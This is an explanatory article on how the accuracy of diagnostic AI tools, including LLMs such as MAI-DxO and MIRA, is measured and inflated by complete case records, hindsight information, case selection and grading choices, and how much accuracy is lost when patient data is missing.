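# Clinical AI diagnosis with incomplete patient data, and whether clinician review catches the errors

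## Diagnostic AI tools and what an accuracy figure means

Diagnostic AI tools are computer programs that take in information about a patient and return the name of a disease, a list of possible diseases, the probability of a disease or a level of urgency. Interest in such programs goes back to the 1950s, when Ledley and Lusted proposed in *Science* testing them on difficult written cases. Researchers still use such cases, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that an AI model outscored physicians on several sets of them.

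A diagnostic tool's accuracy figure depends on the tool and, just as much, on which patients the testers chose and how much of each patient's record the tool received. A hospital that buys the tool because of that figure will use it on other patients, often with less information about each one.

### What goes in and what comes out

An image-reading tool analyses an image, such as a chest X-ray, an MRI scan or a photograph of a skin lesion, and produces a label, a probability or an outline around the suspicious area. Developers usually build each tool to answer a narrow question. For example, the program in *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma* sorts brain tumours into three types before surgery. It isn't designed to classify lesions of any other type.

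Risk scores use tabular data from the electronic health record, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory values and earlier diagnoses. The output is a number, usually the probability that the patient has or will soon develop one particular condition, and the software raises an alert when the number passes a threshold. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (2025) lists sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), acute kidney injury and pneumonia among the target conditions.

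Large language models (LLMs) are trained on very large amounts of text. They take prose as input and produce prose, and many now accept images too. A doctor can paste in a patient's notes and ask for a diagnosis, or a patient can type in symptoms and answer follow-up questions. Many tests of LLMs use case vignettes, which are short written patient cases edited for teaching or testing. Missing data is harder to detect in free text. If a blood result is missing from a risk score, the software can at least detect the empty field, but a paragraph that omits the result has no empty field to detect.

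### The order in which information arrives

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and gather more until they know enough to act. The order varies, but an emergency visit tends to start with the complaint and move through the history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. After that, clinicians can also use the course of the illness as evidence.

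Suppose a daughter brings her 82-year-old mother to the emergency department because she is drowsy and off her food. The triage nurse, who decides how urgently each arrival needs a doctor, has only that complaint and a set of vital signs. The daughter then supplies the history (a cold last week, two new tablets), the doctor hears crackles over one lung, the blood count suggests infection, and an hour or two later a chest X-ray shows a shadow. After three days on antibiotics the patient is better. Her discharge summary opens with the word "pneumonia", and the details that follow fit that diagnosis. Very little at triage pointed to pneumonia, because older patients with it often have lethargy or loss of appetite in place of fever and cough, as the National Academies note. A urinary infection or a side effect of the new tablets would have looked much the same. Presentation-time information is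 what clinicians have at that moment, before the work-up, and it is less than they will have at any later point in the case.

Older studies tried to measure how much the history, examination and laboratory tests each contribute to diagnosis. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, cites a British study of 1975 in which the history accounted for 82.5% of diagnoses among 80 patients, with examination and laboratory tests adding 8.75% each, and a study of 1979 that put the history's share at 56% among 630 patients. *Clinical Skill* cites an American outpatient study of 1992 that found 76% for the history, 12% for the examination and about 10% for laboratory tests. These studies are decades old, and the proportions may well differ in an emergency department with a CT scanner. A figure of about 80% for the history still appears in the AI literature, in *Importance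 of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (2024). If that figure is roughly right, a tool that runs without the history lacks the input that settles most diagnoses.

Brodeur and colleagues measured how much an LLM's diagnoses improved as more information was added to a patient's record. They took the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department and limited each one to the information available at three points: triage, the first encounter with a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and two attending physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's problem. Other physicians, who did not know who had written each list, judged whether it included the right diagnosis or something very close. The model's lists did so for 67.1% of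 patients at triage, 72.4% after the first encounter with a doctor, and 81.6% at admission. From triage to admission, one physician improved from 55.3% to 78.9% and the other from 50.0% to 69.7%.

The model's accuracy figure rose by more than 14 points while the model and the patients stayed the same. The sample is small, so that rise represents 11 patients, and by the time of admission to hospital the model's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write a second opinion and involved no real-time decisions about a patient.

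In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to assign a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They scored agreement with the true level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when given the completed record, at 0.701. Every model did worse at every checkpoint when given a conversation between nurse and patient that grew turn by turn, and the later turns hardly helped. On 50 of these conversations, the researchers let models and clinicians choose when to commit to a level. Three expert clinicians mostly waited for the later turns and scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295.

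These findings call for caution because LLMs wrote most of the conversations and the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, although switching it on brought at most a minor gain. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Brodeur's team gave the model notes from hospital staff, who had already judged what mattered, while Srirag's team gave the models the kind of conversation such notes are based on. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were weakest at the start of a case. It tested 21 LLMs step by step on 29 vignettes, and they scored lowest on the differential diagnosis.

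### What counts as a correct answer

Testers score a diagnostic tool against a reference standard, the diagnosis they count as correct. It may be a biopsy result, the final diagnosis in a published case or another doctor's opinion, and some of these are more reliable than others. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), the reference standard was the urgency level that emergency physicians in Thessaloniki had given to 39,375 patients. The best two of seven LLMs, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched it 61.7% of the time. Some of the mismatches will be the models' errors and some the physicians', and the percentage does not show how many of each there are. Recovery on treatment is also weak evidence that a diagnosis was correct, because a patient may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug.

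For a tool that outputs a ranked list of diagnoses, the scorer must also decide how high the correct one must rank to count. Top-1 accuracy, a strict measure, is the share of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis is correct. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in September 2024, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases, included it somewhere on the list in 78.3%, and offered at least something very close or potentially helpful in 97.9%.

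All of these figures describe the same set of answers. In an article for general readers that NDTV republished, the physician Andrew Parsons reports a "78% accuracy rate" without adding that the correct diagnosis only had to appear on the list. A reader would naturally assume that 78% of patients get the right diagnosis, but on these cases the share is closer to half.

Scorers also have to decide how to count a model's refusal to answer. In *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, a comparison of 2024 models on 324 radiology cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined six cases because, it said, a differential diagnosis from so little information would be irresponsible. The researchers marked all six as wrong. That rule is defensible, but it scores a refusal the same as a confident mistake, and the two are very different in clinical practice.

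### Sensitivity, specificity and who is in the waiting room

Testers report two numbers for tools that check for one particular condition, as most risk scores and many image readers do. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. The tool's output is often a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold. Doctors will accept many false alarms for an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery that needs immediate treatment.

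Neither number tells a doctor what to make of a flag once it appears. For that the doctor needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have the disease, and this depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the patients who go through the tool:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

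A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be used on 1,000 patients in a specialist ward where half have the disease, and on 1,000 in a general clinic where 2% do.

| | Ward (50% ill) | Clinic (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 450 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500 = 90% | 18 of 116 = 15.5% |
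| All patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

Nine in ten of the tool's flags are correct in the ward, but more than five in six are false alarms when the same tool is used in the clinic. Clinicians can misinterpret positive results too. The National Academies cite studies in which clinicians mistook a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient for a real infection.

The bottom row of the table is just as misleading. Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, yet in the clinic a program that declared every patient healthy would score 98%. The mix of cases also affects accuracy figures for LLMs. Six of them together reached 89.11% accuracy on triage in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), where 25 of the 50 vignettes called for immediate emergency care. A rule that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% on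 those 50 vignettes, and would score far less in a population where most complaints can wait.

The effect of a missing test is easier to see in odds. With these error rates, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine, because 90% of sick patients test positive and 10% of healthy patients do. A clinic patient starts at odds of 1 to 49, and one positive result raises them to 9 to 49, which is the 15.5% in the table. If a second, equally accurate test with independent errors is also positive, the odds rise to 81 to 49, or about 62%. If the patient never gets the second test, the estimate stays at 15.5%, whatever its result would have been.

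Many tools print a probability beside the answer, so their calibration also matters. A tool is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the disease. (The National Academies use "calibration" differently, for the way clinicians learn their own limits from feedback.) Calibration can fail even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the developers tuned the tool in the ward, it may print "90%" beside every flag. It will still print "90%" in the clinic, where only 15.5% of flagged patients have the disease, and a doctor who sees only the printed number cannot detect the error.

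Sensitivity and specificity also depend on which patients are tested, and tend to be higher when the sick patients are very sick and the healthy ones plainly well. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, drew on 228,104 visits and had GPT-5-mini read notes on pairs of children and pick the one who needed care more urgently. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better the more the two children differed in urgency. A tester could therefore raise or lower the score by choosing different pairs.

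An accuracy figure applies only to a particular combination of tool, patients and inputs. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, physicians diagnosed emergency cases with 92% accuracy, and three versions of ChatGPT scored 97% to 99%. The two physicians in Boston scored 50% and 55% at triage. Differences in the cases, the information and the scoring are far more likely to explain the gap between the physicians' scores than a nearly twofold difference in skill. The same caution applies to comparing the models' scores across studies.

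Reporting rules already cover much of what a reader needs to know. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* (2026), STARD 2015, a checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, covers how the test and the reference standard are defined, when each is done, and how patients move through the study. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) noted that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared before any such rules existed for AI.

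Anyone planning to use one of these tools on arriving patients needs to know whether its published accuracy figure holds when some of the inputs are missing. If it doesn't, safety depends on clinician review, in which a clinician checks the tool's output before it affects care. Review may not make up for the lost accuracy, because the reviewer often faces the same gaps in the record and may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

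## How accuracy is measured on finished case records

Most accuracy figures for diagnostic LLMs come from cases that doctors had already diagnosed before the test was built. Researchers choose the cases, write them up, decide which diagnosis counts as correct, present each case to the model and grade its answer. Several common choices in this process raise the score. Some raise it by including hindsight information, which is content that exists or was selected because the diagnosis was already known.

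The cases come in three main forms. Exam questions give a short vignette and a set of possible answers. Published journal cases give a longer account of a real patient, usually one whose illness was hard to diagnose. In a simulation, the model starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, and a second program supplies the answers and results from the patient's full file. Microsoft used simulations to test its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, and a mainly German team used one to test MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system.

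### Choosing cases that have an answer

Exam questions are written to have an answer. In *Beyond MedQA*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the test sets used for medical LLMs and found that most give the model simplified cases, dense with relevant facts. A model can solve these with medical knowledge and simple reasoning, whereas an emergency doctor first has to work out which facts are relevant.

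Journal cases are much harder. Many come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each article, an expert reasons towards a diagnosis from the patient's history and early test results, and the confirmed answer appears at the end. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) started with 326 of these articles and excluded 23 that were mainly about managing the patient. It describes the series as puzzles that end in a definitive diagnosis, confirmed by pathology, so the series probably leaves out patients whose illness was never explained.

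Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of the journal's cases into Microsoft's simulation. They acknowledge that the cases also include no patients who are healthy or have benign complaints, so they could not measure false positives. A model inclined to find serious disease in everyone would not be marked down for it on these cases.

Hospital records contain a more ordinary mix of cases, though researchers filter them too. Microsoft and the MIRA team both used MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from one US hospital. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, Microsoft's emergency set contains 488 records of patients admitted from the emergency department. Microsoft used 325 for its published scores and 163 for development. Each record had to include an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The set excludes patients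 who went straight to intensive care.

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA on 574 cases of only eight diseases. More than a quarter of the cases (148) were appendicitis, and MIRA missed two of them. Its accuracy on pneumonia was 72.4%, so a set with more pneumonia and less appendicitis would have lowered its overall accuracy.

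### Writing up a case when the diagnosis is known

Before testing an LLM on a journal case, researchers remove the diagnosis and other text that gives it away. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis* removed the final diagnosis, the expert's discussion and any later imaging or biopsy results. However, whoever wrote the remaining text already knew how the case ended.

One of Microsoft's cases opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, respiratory failure and shadows on his lungs. It then gives one blood result, a hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. A patient that ill will have had many other blood results. A reader can't tell whether the hematocrit was included because it stood out at the time or because the writer knew it would matter.

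Discharge summaries raise the same problem because doctors write them at the end of a hospital stay. Most test sets built from hospital records draw on these summaries. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, illustrate the problem with an invented patient. A 68-year-old woman with hypertension and osteoarthritis arrives at triage with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A summary written from her discharge record mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. It doesn't mention gastrointestinal bleeding, but those details strongly suggest it. She might have told the triage nurse about the stools and ibuprofen, but the doctor might also have included them because the hospital had found the bleeding by then.

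### Deciding which diagnosis is correct

Most journal cases have a strong reference standard because pathology confirmed the diagnosis. Hospital records usually supply only the discharge diagnosis, which is a weaker standard. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of Microsoft's emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed cases are similar, even a flawless diagnostician could be marked wrong on a fair number of them.

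Ferber and colleagues also scored MIRA against discharge diagnoses. They concede that a single label can misrepresent performance, because the record may omit some of what was known when the patient arrived.

Mistakes in the reference standard usually lower a model's score, but they can also raise it. In tests built on hospital records, the same doctors often write both the case description and the reference diagnosis at the end of the patient's stay. A doctor who mistakes heart failure for pneumonia will tend to write a history that fits pneumonia. A model that reads this history and answers "pneumonia" is then marked correct.

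### Presenting the case

A model that guesses at random on four-option exam questions would score 25% on average, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and some newer test sets offer ten options to lower that score. The options also list diseases for the model to consider, which is help it wouldn't have with a real patient.

Researchers who use journal cases have mostly given the model the whole case at once and asked for a differential diagnosis, as in the test of o1-preview on 143 cases. Nori and colleagues object that this assumes perfect information. In their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), the model starts with two or three sentences about the case. It can then ask about the history or physical examination, order a test by name, or commit to a final diagnosis. A second LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as gatekeeper. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and releases a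 finding only when the model specifically asks for it.

When the published case didn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available. The benchmark's designers found that this reply revealed which requests were unlikely to lead to the diagnosis and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. They therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, including both real and invented results. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis.

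The change removed a clue, but it also means that SDBench no longer tests models on missing data, because every properly worded request gets a result. In an emergency department, some tests are never done and some results arrive too late. A high SDBench score shows that a model requests the right information, but it is little evidence of how well the model diagnoses patients when that information is missing or late.

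MIRA questions a simulated patient, an LLM that answers only from the history in the discharge summary. Ferber and colleagues audited 933 conversations between this patient and either MIRA or a physician, and found none in which the simulated patient revealed the diagnosis too early. They then tried to trick it into doing so with 880 hostile prompts, and it never did. They checked for diagnoses and diagnostic conclusions, so they would have missed a history whose author had picked out the symptoms that pointed to the diagnosis, as with the woman with tarry stools.

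### Grading the answer

SDBench uses OpenAI's o3 to grade free-text diagnoses against the reference diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. An answer gets four points if it identifies the core disease but misses a secondary detail or gets it slightly wrong, and treatment would stay much the same. Nori and colleagues count four or five points as correct, which makes clinical sense but is more lenient than requiring an exact match.

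Physicians regraded 112 answers that o3 had graded, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. Their agreement with o3 was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the doctors' answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought o3 had been too strict.

In 2025 o3 was also the model inside MAI-DxO, so it was grading its own answers. This can bias the marks considerably. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's paper on its medical system AMIE, describes a test in which Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between AI-written treatment plans and reference plans. It chose the AI-written plans 75% to 95% of the time on average. The researchers attributed this to the known bias of automatic graders towards machine-written text. There is less room for this bias when a grader checks one diagnosis against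 a reference. The physicians' regrading also suggests that SDBench's marks are about right.

### MAI-DxO in 2025 and 2026

In MAI-DxO, a single LLM plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth blocks expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for mistakes. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

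The 2025 preprint reports that o3 alone reached 78.6% accuracy on the 304 journal cases, with tests that would have cost an estimated $7,850 per patient. One panel running on o3 reached 81.9% and lowered the estimated cost to $4,735, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The 85.5% figure comes from a larger arrangement, in which several panels worked on each case independently and another panel chose the best diagnosis, at an estimated $7,184 per patient.

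Nori and colleagues compared these results with 21 physicians from the US and UK, who averaged 19.9% accuracy, with the best reaching 41%. The physicians worked on the 56 most recent cases. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on those cases than on the full set, so the different case sets don't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the study's rules, which barred the physicians from search engines, LLMs and all other outside resources because the published cases were available online. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors, who in practice might refer patients like these to a specialist.

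*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. According to the passages quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), MAI-DxO now runs on GPT-5 and reached 83.2% accuracy on the journal cases. It reached 80.3% on the 325 emergency admissions.

| | 2025 preprint, journal cases | 2026 paper, journal cases | 2026 paper, emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
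| Underlying model | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Model alone | 78.6% | 78.9% | No significant difference from MAI-DxO |
| MAI-DxO | 81.9% with one panel, 85.5% with several | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Generalist physicians | 19.9% without references | 22% without references, 36.1% with them | 46.8% |

The score with the newer model is lower, at 83.2% compared with 85.5%, most likely because the two figures come from different arrangements of the system. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-5 alone ordered tests worth about $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO cut that by about $3,000, to roughly $5,400, and added about four points of accuracy. That cost is closer to the cost of the single panel in 2025 than to that of the arrangement with several panels. If the 2026 figure also comes from a single panel, it should be compared with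 the 2025 single-panel score of 81.9%, and the score rose slightly.

Physicians scored 36.1% with reference materials, about 14 points higher than without them. That gain is more than three times what the panel added to GPT-5. The headline claim of "up to 4 times more accurate" uses the physicians' score without reference materials, 22%. MAI-DxO scored 2.3 times as high as the physicians with reference materials, and 1.7 times as high as the physicians on the emergency cases. Neither version of the study included the specialists or medical teams who normally handle such difficult patients.

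Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model, and the panel helps weaker models more. UA.News reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 46.4% alone to nearly 69% with the panel. On the emergency cases, the panel did not significantly improve accuracy or cost. MAI-DxO's results are good evidence that current LLMs can work through a difficult case when they can get any finding they request. The emergency admissions, on which it scored 80.3%, are closer to everyday medicine, but their records still have a settled diagnosis and a gatekeeper supplies missing findings.

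### MIRA's results on simulated records

Besides diagnosing, MIRA can choose from over 85,000 options in its simulated record system, including tests, prescriptions, operations and hospital admission. In the June 2026 *Nature* study, its diagnosis matched the discharge diagnosis in 88.9% of the 574 cases. Ferber and colleagues also gave 311 of those cases to two groups of physicians, who used the same simulated patient and tools. MIRA scored 87.8% on these cases, four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians scored 71.1%.

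The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports the objection that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors, which can inflate an accuracy score. This is true of blood tests. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values in the original hospital records, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians. The physicians ordered slightly more scans. Part of MIRA's lead may come from having more blood results, which an AI agent can order with almost no effort, while a person has to request each one through an unfamiliar interface.

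Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient may give more orderly answers than people do in an emergency department, with fewer omissions and contradictions. They argue that this affects MIRA and the physicians equally. An equal effect would keep the comparison fair, but the 87.8% figure could still be too high for real patients. The argument also assumes that a tidy written history helps an experienced doctor as much as it helps an LLM, which nobody has shown. The underlying model may also have been trained on MIMIC-IV, although the researchers think this is unlikely because access requires registration. They suggest treating the result as a possible upper bound.

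The models tested were about two years old, according to The Next Web, so newer ones would probably score higher on the same cases. But a newer model would not make the simulated patient more realistic. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre described MIRA and AMIE as research developments, not systems in use in hospitals.

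### How much the write-up gives away

Zhu and colleagues designed an audit, HINDAUDIT, to measure how much hindsight information raises scores like these. They checked three possible sources. The program that supplies test results may have access to the diagnosis, and it may draw on a record that doctors completed afterwards. The case description given to the model may also come from such a record.

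They began with 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, covering the 50 most common groups of diagnoses. They excluded injuries, mental illness and patients transferred from elsewhere. For the main comparison they used 1,053 of these admissions and prepared several descriptions of each one:

- The shortest gave only the patient's sex and main complaint.
- The presentation-time record added the vital signs, pain score and urgency level from triage, along with allergies, past illnesses and family history.
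- The benchmark-style summary was an LLM's account of the patient before admission, written under the instructions of DiagGym, an existing benchmark. A filter threw out any summary that stated the diagnosis.
- The discharge history was the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four LLMs read each description and ranked the 50 groups. The table gives their mean top-1 accuracy.

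| What the models read | Original text | Diagnosis names deleted | Repeat on other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Presentation-time record | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

Every row of a column used the same models and patients, but accuracy was about 20 points higher with the discharge history than with the presentation-time record, and about 14 points higher with the benchmark-style summary. When the researchers deleted diagnosis names from every description, all the scores fell by a few points and the gaps between them stayed the same. Rewriting the presentation-time record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so format didn't explain the gaps either.

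Zhu and colleagues found the gap while exploring the data, after their planned tests had shown no leak through the simulated results. They then set a criterion for replication and repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients from the same hospital, and the result met the criterion. The size of the gap is less certain, because rewording one model's prompt shrank its gap to 10 points for the summary and 7 for the discharge history.

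Many of the clues are ordinary medical words that wouldn't appear in a list of diagnoses. "Melena", the term for black stools, points to gastrointestinal bleeding, and "flatus" points to a blocked intestine. The summary helped most with diagnoses that doctors usually confirm by a scan or procedure, such as intestinal obstruction, where accuracy rose by 48 points. It didn't help with headache or with nausea and vomiting, where the complaint is more or less the diagnosis. The filter also missed diagnosis words, which remained in 46.9% of the summaries that passed it.

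Benchmark designers have worried more about the simulator that supplies test results, but the audit's findings on it are mostly reassuring. Telling the simulator the diagnosis made its laboratory results at most 1.4 points better at predicting that diagnosis. LLM gatekeepers like SDBench's produced results that were less informative than the real test results.

One exploratory finding was in the opposite direction. Among 175 patients with conditions that blood tests usually establish, such as kidney failure, an AI agent's top five diagnoses included the right one more often with a gatekeeper's results than with the real ones, by 8 percentage points. The gatekeeper may have made these patients too typical. When it had the full history and the diagnosis, it changed 61% of unexpectedly normal results to the abnormal results expected for the disease. When it had only the patient's sex and main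 complaint, it changed 39%. The audit covered only laboratory results, so a gatekeeper that writes scan or biopsy reports could reveal more about the diagnosis.

Even when AI agents could order tests, their accuracy depended on which case description they started from. Six agents could each request up to eight examinations and received the real results. Their mean accuracy was 30.7% when they started from the presentation-time record, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. The ranking of the six hardly changed, so a benchmark based on finished case records can still show which model is better, even if its scores are too high to describe performance at the bedside.

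Zhu and colleagues call the gap of 14 to 20 points an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote when the patient arrived, so the presentation-time record lacks the patient's own account of the illness. A doctor could have learned some of what the discharge history adds by asking the patient, so the gap includes both legitimate information and hindsight, and the data can't separate them. The past illnesses in the presentation-time record also came from the discharge summary and may contain some hindsight, which would make the measured gap too small. That effect is probably minor, because the models did almost as well on sex and main complaint alone.

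The researchers ran everything on their own server so that no patient text left it, and the four LLMs in the table were small (Phi-4 and three versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters). A frontier model might get more out of a sparse triage record, or it might be better at picking up hints in a discharge history. Among the six agents, the largest gained less from the summary than the smallest (5.9 points against 8.4), but the pattern across the others was uneven. The accuracy figures are not comparable with MAI-DxO's 83%, because the audit used a forced choice among 50 groups to measure how much information each text carries.

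Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers build cases from what staff documented when the patient arrived, or else publish a score based on that information beside every headline score. They advise against relying on filters that search for the name of the diagnosis. Designers who do remove names should delete them, because replacing them with a placeholder made the diagnosis easier for a text classifier to guess. Simulators should also work from information documented at arrival where possible, and designers should report how informative the simulated results are compared with real ones.

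Measuring how much of the gap comes from hindsight requires notes written at the time of admission. The Boston emergency study of o1 used records cut off at successive points in the visit, and the same design could be used to compare a discharge history with the notes written before it.

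## How much accuracy is lost when information is missing

A clinic's patients don't all have the same gaps in their records. One arrives with a referral letter and last week's blood results, and another arrives by ambulance with neither. If each combination of present and missing information counts as a pattern, a tool's accuracy in that clinic is a weighted average:

accuracy in the clinic = sum over all patterns of (share of patients with the pattern × accuracy on those patients)

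Here is an invented example.

| What is missing | Share of patients | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 90% | 36 points |
| Laboratory results | 40% | 70% | 28 points |
| Laboratory results and history | 20% | 55% | 11 points |
| All patients | 100% | | 75% |

Testers who use only complete records would report 90% accuracy for this tool, but the clinic would get 75%. Accuracy would fall to 68% at a second clinic that had complete records for 20% of its patients, no laboratory results for 40%, and neither laboratory results nor a history for the other 40%.

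Some studies deliberately exclude patients with incomplete data. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which tested ten frontier models on hospital patients, excluded records without a presenting complaint, history or examination, as well as cases of suspected pneumonia without a chest X-ray and suspected stroke without a brain scan. These exclusions are reasonable because the reference diagnosis is less reliable when nobody did the test that would settle it. But the resulting score belongs in the top row of the table and doesn't apply to a patient who is still waiting for the X-ray.

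Measuring accuracy for every pattern of missing information would take many patients, because six kinds of information, each present or missing, make 64 patterns, and some will be rare. Researchers therefore often use masking, which means deleting one kind of information from complete cases and running the tool again. The patients stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the deletion. But real gaps have causes. A patient may have no CT scan because the doctor saw no need for one, or because the patient was too unstable to move. Such patients are not much like those whose scans a researcher deleted, so masking gives only a rough estimate of the tool's accuracy when information is really missing.

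### Separating the missing facts from the tool's mistakes

Suppose that among patients who look just like the drowsy 82-year-old at triage, 40% have pneumonia, 35% have a urinary infection and 25% are reacting to their tablets. Anyone who has to name a single diagnosis does best by always answering "pneumonia", which is right for 40% of them. No doctor or model can do better without more information. If a tool is right for only 30%, the 10-point gap is due to the tool rather than the missing information.

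The loss from missing data therefore has two parts:

accuracy lost = loss for an ideal diagnostician + extra loss from the tool

Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when laboratory results are missing, and an ideal diagnostician's falls from 95% to 80%. The missing results account for 15 of the 20 points the tool lost, and its handling of the remaining data accounts for five. A better model could recover those five points, but recovering the other 15 requires doing the laboratory tests.

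No ideal diagnostician exists to test, so the nearest substitute is a group of clinicians working from the same reduced records. If their accuracy falls about as much as the tool's, the missing information probably explains most of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians also make mistakes, but without it researchers can't separate the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by how the tool handles incomplete records.

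### Deleting parts of a complete case

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) ran a masking experiment on 469 written cases. They took 170 from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the rest from two test sets, MediQ and MedQA. An LLM sorted the information in each case into six categories: symptoms, social history, past medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. The researchers then deleted one category at a time and asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, for a diagnosis.

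| Category deleted | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 19.8 points |
| Imaging | 16.6 points |
| Symptoms | 7.2 points |
| Physical examination | 7.1 points |

These losses are large for a model that was right only 37% to 50% of the time on complete cases, depending on the source of the case.

The order differs from that in older studies of real consultations, which attributed most diagnoses to the history and about a tenth to laboratory tests. In those studies, doctors took the history first and recorded whether it was enough for a diagnosis. Masking instead measures what a category adds when the model already has all the others, and a case that has lost its symptoms still has an examination, blood results and a scan that point to the same diagnosis. The choice of cases also contributes to the difference, because people who write exam questions and quiz cases often put the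 deciding clue in a test result.

The four losses also can't be added together, because the same case can count in two rows. If a diagnosis depends on both a blood count and a scan, the model misses it when either one is deleted. The sum would be 50.7 points, which is more than the model's accuracy on complete cases.

Wong and colleagues measured the combined loss by deleting everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. Accuracy fell to 9% on the journal cases, 26% on MediQ and 15% on MedQA. Across all 469 cases, average accuracy fell from about 45% to 16%, so the model lost nearly two-thirds of its correct answers. In a hindsight audit that used different models and real admissions, Zhu and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between sparse triage records and full discharge histories.

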